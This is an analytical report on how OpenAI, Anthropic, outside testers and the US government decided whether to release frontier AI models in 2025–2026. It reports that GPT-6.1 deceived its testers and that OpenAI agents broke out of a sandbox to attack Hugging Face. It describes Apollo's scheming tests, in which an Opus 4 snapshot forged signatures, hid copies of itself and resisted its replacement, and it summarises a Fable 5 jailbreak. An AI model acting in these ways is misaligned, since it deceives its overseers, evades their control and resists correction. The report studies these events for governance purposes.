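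A cancellation nevertheless went further than the SAG usually does, since it tends to recommend the least disruptive measure that deals with the risk. The group could have proposed a release to a few trusted organisations, as with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, but that helps mainly against malicious users. It helps less when a model deceives the people it works for, because trusted users would be exposed to the deception too. OpenAI may also have decided that correcting the model would be easier than building safeguards around it.

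Jackson finds reasons to doubt some people's suspicion that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to make its technology seem more powerful. OpenAI cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Investors had also been reacting badly to news about the safety of AI models. A company that wanted publicity could have sought it in a way less likely to hurt its business.

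The cancellation applied to only one version. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while working on the faults. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted that month in his newsletter *AI #195*. It is not publicly known who approved that release or what role the SAG or the SSC played. Comparing the two models' results on the alignment tests would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI had corrected the faults or accepted more risk. If it had corrected them, the staff who ran the tests had improved the product as well as delaying it.

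### Working safeguards or a choice by executives

The Critical finding of 7 August is the best evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked as designed. The company had defined the threshold more than a year earlier, when it had no model near that level. When its tests indicated that Astra might have crossed it, OpenAI announced restrictions within a day. It later released the model but limited access to the ability that had caused concern. This sequence would be hard to explain if the framework had no effect on the company's decisions.

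The broader pauses look more like a choice by executives after the Hugging Face break-in. The framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development, but it did not require a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on all the latest models that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its agents had just attacked another company while supposedly confined to a sandbox, so executives had an obvious reason to slow down even without advice from the SAG.

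They also faced pressure from current and former staff. At a company-wide meeting reported in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with competing laboratories, after several resignations and public warnings by former researchers (Siddiqui, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* also points to a less principled motive. GPT-6 Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing power, and a shortage could make a company less eager to launch another demanding model. But the shortage cannot explain the August pauses, which came before Astra's release, and OpenAI could have justified a delay for lack of computing power without reporting deception in GPT-6.1.

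Competition discouraged a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require one. OpenAI therefore risked losing ground while Anthropic continued. In a later post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on shared thresholds and stop at each one until they could show that their safeguards were adequate. They argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal also serves OpenAI's interests, since it would slow the company's competitors too.

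These explanations are compatible. The break-in gave executives a reason to take bad test results seriously, and the tests showed which models were dangerous and how. The staff who designed and ran the tests almost certainly influenced the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.1 had passed its alignment tests, OpenAI would presumably have released it in October.

This does not show that the SAG or the SSC had influence. Executives who see alarming results may decide to stop before any committee gives its opinion. The SAG may have helped earlier by approving the threat model for cyberattacks, and may have recommended each restriction OpenAI adopted. The SSC may have told Altman privately that it would block GPT-6.1. But the known facts would be the same if leadership had made every decision on the advice of Jain's staff and informed both groups afterwards.

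### Whether leadership should be able to override the SAG

In July 2026, before OpenAI announced any of its decisions about Astra, the Future of Life Institute urged the company to end leadership's power to override the SAG. Later events do not settle whether it should, because the power matters only when leadership and the SAG disagree. Leadership chose caution in August and September, and there is no public evidence that the SAG wanted to stop a launch that leadership wanted to approve.

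The main argument for making the SAG's decisions binding is that leadership may not stay cautious. The summer's decisions followed an embarrassing security failure, which made restraint easier to defend. Jackson argues that companies have strong financial reasons to offer the best model available, and that even a responsible decision by OpenAI does not make it safe to rely on private companies. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies can release them. A binding SAG would be a much smaller reform, but it would at least stop a chief executive under pressure from dismissing the group's objection alone.

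OpenAI's rules already limit one way of giving in to such pressure. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. But it must confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Leadership does not have a similar duty to announce when it rejects the SAG's advice about a particular launch. Requiring such an announcement would leave the decision with the chief executive but make it harder to override the SAG.

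Giving the SAG the final decision would also have drawbacks. Its members are employees who could be too cautious or mistaken about the evidence, and nobody could overrule them if their vote were binding. A binding vote might also do little to make the group more independent. As long as Altman appoints its members for one-year terms, he could replace those who blocked a launch, and they would know this when they voted.

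It might be better to let the SAG's objection stand unless the SSC agreed to set it aside. The SSC, which Kolter chairs, is independent of Altman and can already delay a release. It can also review decisions, but the framework does not require leadership to get its agreement before rejecting the SAG's advice. With this change, Altman could not override the SAG without the consent of people who do not run the product. The change would work only if the SAG could send its objections directly to the SSC, so that the committee did not depend on Altman's account of them.

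## Anthropic's scaling officer, its trust and the release of Claude models

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, must both approve the company's risk assessments, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can launch a model against the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of Anthropic's board, has to approve these assessments in only one situation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 and restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Between the two decisions, it gave up its general promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Its rules let the people who apply such promises propose changes to them.

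### Who decides under the current policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

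Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it. They send their decision to the board and the Trust afterwards.

| | Role in an ordinary Risk Report | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Approves it with the officer | Proposes changes to the policy with the officer |
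| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves it with the chief executive | Approves relevant development and deployment decisions; interprets the policy |
| Board of directors | Learns of the decision afterwards | Approves changes to the policy; supervises management |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Learns of the decision afterwards | Elects most directors; advises; can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers |

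The exception concerns "marginal risk". Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but argue that it should continue because other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The company therefore needs the Trust's consent when it has a tempting excuse to continue. But the officer interprets the policy, and so may decide whether the argument played a "major" role. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4 Turbo, when executives disagreed about whether the model needed review.

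The officer appears to have a veto, since the policy requires both the officer and the chief executive to approve a report. However, the policy has no procedure for settling disagreements between them, and the officer is a member of staff. When Anthropic released Opus 4, the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders. A co-founder can probably resist a chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee could, but also has more money at stake in a successful launch. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the co-founders own about 240 million shares each. Each has, however, pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

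Risk Reports do not coincide with launches. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the board or the Trust to see the analysis first. The Trust may know about the model before its release, because Anthropic has to brief it regularly on training and test results. The board also receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy. Such updates might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2022, when they learned of Microsoft's unapproved test in India from an employee in a hallway.

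### Who controls the Trust

The Trust had four members and one empty seat in October 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so Amodei cannot replace them the way Altman can replace members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

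In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A former central banker may ask excellent questions about risk, but would need help to judge a technical argument about whether a model is hiding its abilities. The Trust's right to request an outside review is therefore particularly useful.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, the Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management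 or strategy.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. It can stop a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. But to stop an ordinary launch, it would have to persuade or replace the directors it chose, which could take longer than the launch itself. The threat of replacement might be enough if the directors heard of the plan in time.

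*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that in early October the Trust controlled four of the seven board seats but had filled only three. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei would have decided the outcome if the board had split evenly between the Trust's directors and the others. The Trust could have prevented such a tie by filling its empty seat.

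The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust had chosen both. Anthropic's policy gives the committee no separate role in approving models, whereas OpenAI's equivalent committee can delay a release.

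It is less clear how others could weaken the Trust. According to loops, nobody could convert the Trust's special share into an ordinary one without the Trust's consent before the share sale. But the Trust's governing agreement is not public, and an older critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust on undisclosed terms. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the co-founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

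If he is right, the structure protects the Trust well from outside investors, who cannot outvote the founders, but less well from the people who build the models. The founders would still need employees' support to remove the Trust, which is a useful obstacle because staff who care about safety could refuse.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's earlier models had used the second level, ASL-2. To use ASL-2 for a new model, the company had to show that the model's abilities were still well short of the thresholds for the stricter level, ASL-3. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was whether it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

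Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold. But the model had more knowledge of such weapons than its predecessors, and the company could not rule out the danger as it had for those earlier models. On 22 May 2025 it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for people who found ways around them, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

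The policy gave this decision to Amodei and Kaplan. It is one of the clearest examples of a written rule shaping a launch, because the rule set out in advance how to treat uncertainty. Mark Zuckerberg allowed surgery filters on Instagram because he had seen no data proving harm, whereas under Anthropic's rule a lack of proof was a reason against relying on the weaker safeguards. The rule did not settle every question about the model, since Apollo Research had separately advised against releasing an early version for other reasons.

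The safeguards did not prevent the release of Opus 4, so they mainly inconvenienced people with legitimate questions about biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei later wrote that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that competitors sometimes use this strictness as a selling point. Amodei was describing these safeguards in general, not only those on Opus 4.

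Anthropic had also made the stricter level easier to meet eight days before the launch. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that few employees could steal one, and that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from theft. This argument is reasonable, although a thief could run the model without the classifiers. The timing is awkward because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before first having to apply it to a new model.

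### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to Amodei. In April it announced that only selected organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use to find and fix flaws in their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

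Anthropic restricted Mythos because of a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found from public evidence that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The first finding supports the restriction, since a criminal who can exploit known flaws more easily can do great damage without discovering new ones.

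No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have required Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Even the July version has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. On 2 April, Anthropic had clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it, and it used the same kind of freedom to restrict Mythos. Amodei and the officer presumably approved the restriction, because the officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, but in defending the decision, Amodei presented it as the company's choice.

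OpenAI, by contrast, had a written threshold for hacking ability, which GPT-6 Astra reached. The two companies still ended up with similar restrictions, so a company can be cautious without such a rule. But if Anthropic had one, its advisers could cite it if executives wanted to release the next powerful hacking model immediately.

Amodei estimated that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though he was defending the company's record against a critic at the time. His estimate has some support, because by October Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting flaws. If the lead lasted about eight months, a four-month wait would have used up about half of it. Defenders would also have had only a limited time to fix their software before a competitor's model could be used to attack it.

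### How the promise to pause changed

When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it wrote that the safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In October 2024 it reaffirmed a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, version 2.2 let the company reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were.

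Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving models that can dramatically accelerate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
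- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match their overall safety.

In other cases the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot make the industry safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to do useful safety research. The company acknowledges that this had not yet happened. It also came to see fixed lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid.

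The new promises are unlikely to apply often. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. The second promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Neither promise covers the large range of situations in which competition is close and some companies are reckless. Anthropic is now free to decide as it likes in those situations, which are also the ones in which its investors and customers would press it hardest to continue.

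The process for changing the policy makes this more serious. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board could therefore remove the Trust's power over marginal-risk decisions without the Trust's agreement, although the Trust could respond by replacing directors.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed a rule because it proved impractical or because it had become inconvenient. In 2024, the company completed a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline had led to rushed tests. On 10 February 2026, it reported that confidently ruling out one threshold for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult", and it replaced the policy two weeks later. Anthropic had decided that its latest model was below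 the threshold and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so the timing does not prove that it was escaping a rule it was about to break.

Other changes have strengthened oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust its powers over outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Risk Reports also let the company signal that the industry's risks are unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Such candour may be better than a promise that executives expect to abandon under pressure, but it reduces the danger only if somebody acts on the warning.

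Critics have increasingly doubted that Anthropic would slow down on its own. Mowshowitz wrote in October that the company would do so only if the whole industry did, though it would let outside evaluators work inside it either way. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, some arguing that it had pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. These complaints go beyond the wording of version 3 to Anthropic's whole strategy.

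### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

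The announcement is evidence against Mowshowitz's prediction, because Anthropic acted before its competitors had agreed to do the same. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race. After already moving dozens of employees from building models to safety and security work, the company also began moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

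Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, December 2026). These findings may have influenced the pause in releases, although Amodei gave other reasons.

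Neither Nolan nor Lotz mentions the Responsible Scaling Officer or the Trust. The officer and the Trust may have advised a delay, but Amodei could have ordered one without them. The announcement therefore does not settle the argument about version 3. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously in November, but the critics want a rule that would still apply if its leaders became less cautious.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legal limits on its speed. One would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

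### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

An outside review can expose weak reasoning even if the reviewer cannot stop a launch. Anthropic requires one when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an independent safety researcher would need to judge the company's conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that a report's omissions meet this standard. The Trust can also request a review in other cases, but that review may be private.

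Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost the entire report and assess its evidence, its reasoning and the company's decisions about what to withhold. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise criticise the report and the company's conduct. Their right to publish is stronger than METR's was with gpt-oss, when OpenAI had METR remove a comparison with a confidential draft.

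The main weakness is that customers may already be using the models by the time the reviewers' findings appear. Reviewers receive the report after Amodei and the officer have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this.

METR did an early review of this kind in October 2025, before version 3. It examined a pilot report on the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, and agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was less independent in one respect, because it includes a review of the sabotage assessment by Claude itself. Claude may find real mistakes, but it cannot replace an outside reviewer, because a model capable of sabotage might also mislead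 people about the danger.

Whether the next report needs an outside review depends partly on the threshold for automated research. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods would normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, so the threshold would be an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year.

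On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had published a system card concluding, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it. Both statements can be true because the policy lets the company count progress it expects but has not yet observed.

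However, the review requirement applies to a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic treats its announcement as a judgement about the company's progress rather than about any particular model, it could conclude that a review is still optional. The officer would normally settle that question. The Trust can avoid the dispute by requesting a review of the next Risk Report, due by the end of February 2027.

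## Outside testers and government requests to hold back a model

Outside testers examine a model before launch but normally have no say in whether the company releases it. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one tester, Apollo Research, had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. The company corrected much of the behaviour that prompted the warning and launched a later version without Apollo test results for it. A government can do more than advise. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, and the company withdrew the model for all users for nearly three weeks. That month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

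### What testers get before a launch

For its July 2026 index, which graded nine companies, the Future of Life Institute used system cards and a survey of the companies to collect the terms on which outside testers worked. It found details of outside testing for the latest models from four of the nine.

| Company and model | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Publishing results from before the launch |
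|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | "Helpful-only" model without filters | Two to three weeks | Only with OpenAI's approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model with relevant safety filters switched off | Two to three weeks | Google publishes its own summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Unreleased version with its reasoning visible | Not stated | Allowed after Anthropic's review |
| Meta, Muse Spark | "Helpful-only" model without filters | Not stated | Not stated |

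A helpful-only model is one that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, so testers can measure what it can do without being blocked by refusals. None of the arrangements gives a tester a vote on the launch.

Testers can publish freely about tests they run on GPT-5.5 after its release, but a non-disclosure agreement covers results from before the launch, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system card. A tester therefore cannot easily warn the public while a warning could still stop a release. Some government institutes also prefer to keep their full findings confidential.

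OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. The company listed METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to it, but did not include Apollo Research or two other private testers. Even an unconditional fee can make a tester cautious, because the developer can hire someone else for the next model.

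Outside tests can also come too late to protect the company itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many of OpenAI's own teams had access to it for normal use. Meta's outside testers finished before that stage. A model that sabotages research or copies itself to another computer could do so inside the company before any customer uses it. OpenAI acknowledged in its answers that strong hacking ability makes these risks more plausible.

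### Too little time and information

Charnock and colleagues reported that testers often had only days to test models in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that the longest any of their testers had was two to three weeks. That looks like an improvement, but other testers may have had much less time. Anthropic did not state how long the British institute had with Opus 4.7, so it is unclear whether the company has given testers more time since the 2025 complaint.

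The other main problem is that testers know little about how the developer reached its own conclusions, and more time would not solve that. The Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of each company's own tests for dangerous abilities and found none for any of the nine companies' latest models. Outside testers mostly add tests of their own, so they may never see enough of a developer's test to notice a flaw in it.

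METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk shows what a developer can choose to share. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal critique, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below a higher threshold for autonomy. METR could check Anthropic's reasoning against this material, but much of it came from Anthropic itself.

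Developers have given reasons for the limits. OpenAI says its non-disclosure terms protect confidential information, and notes that METR found the redactions in an earlier report had not changed the conclusions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both gave testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers, but said that technical feasibility sometimes determined how high. Google also does not keep the testers' prompts or the model's answers. This protects the test, because a developer that kept them could train a later model on the questions and make the test useless.

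Outside testers can also lack the capacity to evaluate a model. According to OpenAI, METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly because it had limited capacity and prioritized a longer joint project on automated research and loss of control. OpenAI's plan to host METR, Apollo and two other groups on its premises could give testers more time and information. It will do less for their independence, since they will work more closely with the staff whose models they judge.

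### The government institutes

The US and British governments each have an institute that tests AI models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement does not mention any power to delay a launch.

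An institute can be most useful when a company shows it safeguards that are still in development. OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. According to OpenAI's survey answers, this access made weaknesses easier to find. The company can then fix them before releasing the model.

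Such repairs are probably the institutes' most common form of influence, but outsiders can seldom measure it. OpenAI's answers do not list the weaknesses the institute found or the ones the company fixed before release. Publishing the details could help attackers, but a company could safely report how many serious weaknesses testers found and how many remained at launch.

### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

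Anthropic hired Apollo to look for dangers in Opus 4 that its own staff might have missed. Apollo tests for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by deceiving the people it works for. It places the model in a fictional company, gives it a goal and some software tools, and watches what it does when deception would help. Some tests push the model strongly toward the goal, such as by telling it that nothing else matters, while others only state the goal.

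Apollo tested an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. It schemed at least occasionally in almost every test, even without the strong push. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes the most extreme example, in which the model tried to preserve a fictional farming company's animal welfare policy after its own replacement. It forged a "legally binding" commitment with fake signatures, made hidden copies of itself, and wrote scripts to keep restoring its preferred settings. The plan would probably have failed even in the test, because the model set up one of the scripts incorrectly.

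Apollo considered the snapshot's rate of deception so high that it wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally", though it did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe by scheming. Anthropic published this advice in the system card on launch day, and news outlets had reported it by the next day (Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025)). Few of the other advisory bodies described so far have had their objections published by the company that received them.

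Anthropic largely agreed with the findings and called the increase in such behaviour over its previous model "highly concerning". It thought the main cause was that the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts. While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only training data that included harmful system prompts. They did not think this omission was the only cause, and had to change the model's training in several ways to correct the problem. Anthropic reported that the final version would very rarely follow such instructions.

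The company also pointed out weaknesses in the tests. Most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", some used obviously invented company names, and none used the kind of instructions an ordinary assistant would get. These are fair reasons to doubt that the tests predict everyday behaviour, but they do not explain why Opus 4 did so much worse than earlier models on the same kind of test.

### Whether anyone retested the final model

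At launch, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version of Opus 4. It judged from its own automated audits of similar situations that the model behaved roughly like its other released models. Customers therefore had only Anthropic's assurance that the problem Apollo had warned about in an earlier version was mostly gone.

Apollo repeated its tests after the release, and the results only partly supported that assurance. When the tests stated a goal without the strong push, or gave no goal at all, the released Opus 4 schemed about half as often as the early snapshot. Anthropic's corrections had clearly helped in this more realistic setting, but the model still schemed more often than any of the company's smaller Sonnet models. With the strong push, the rate did not change significantly.

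By then, Apollo Research was unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the model, which safety level the company had assigned it, or which safeguards would apply. It also found it hard to predict real behaviour from artificial tests. Apollo described its advice as a "soft recommendation" and wrote that it should have asked Anthropic to investigate the cause and do more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic did something close to this, but Apollo had wanted the work finished before internal use as well. Anthropic did not state in its account of the advice whether its staff were already using the snapshot.

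Anthropic acted on the warning, but Apollo's influence is harder to establish because the company's own staff had seen much of the same behaviour and had reasons to correct it anyway. Apollo's independent finding probably made the problem harder to dismiss and may have led Anthropic to work more thoroughly. The published advice also gave the public a way to judge the final model. There is no evidence that the advice changed the launch date.

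### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. In the preceding weeks, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

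Three days later, Anthropic received a letter suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

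The legal basis was export control, which lets the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The letter cited national security authorities, but Anthropic did not name the specific regulation in either of its two public statements. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of these powers in this way. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

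The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic complied but disagreed that such a finding justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

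A technical finding by outside researchers had prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon, one of its partners in defensive cybersecurity, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

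If Anthropic's results are right, the finding showed a gap in the safeguards but not a new danger, because attackers could already get this help elsewhere. The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders have only the company's account. Officials may also have worried about what else the technique could get the model to do.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next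 day, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic does not say in its account whether CAISI examined Amazon's report before the department acted. If nobody asked it to, the government suspended a model on safety grounds without consulting its own AI testing experts. CAISI's later work seems to have helped end the suspension.

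Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with company staff working alongside the testers. It began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's assessment, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first. An agreed scale would have given officials and the company a common basis for debating whether the order was justified.

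Amazon's finding was much narrower than Apollo's, but it affected the public far more because it reached officials who could compel the company to act. The faster response to Amazon's finding had some justification, since Fable 5 was already in use, while Apollo had examined an unfinished version that Anthropic could still correct. But Apollo's warning at least went to people who could examine the model and argue about the evidence before deciding.

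### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which cites one unnamed source. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

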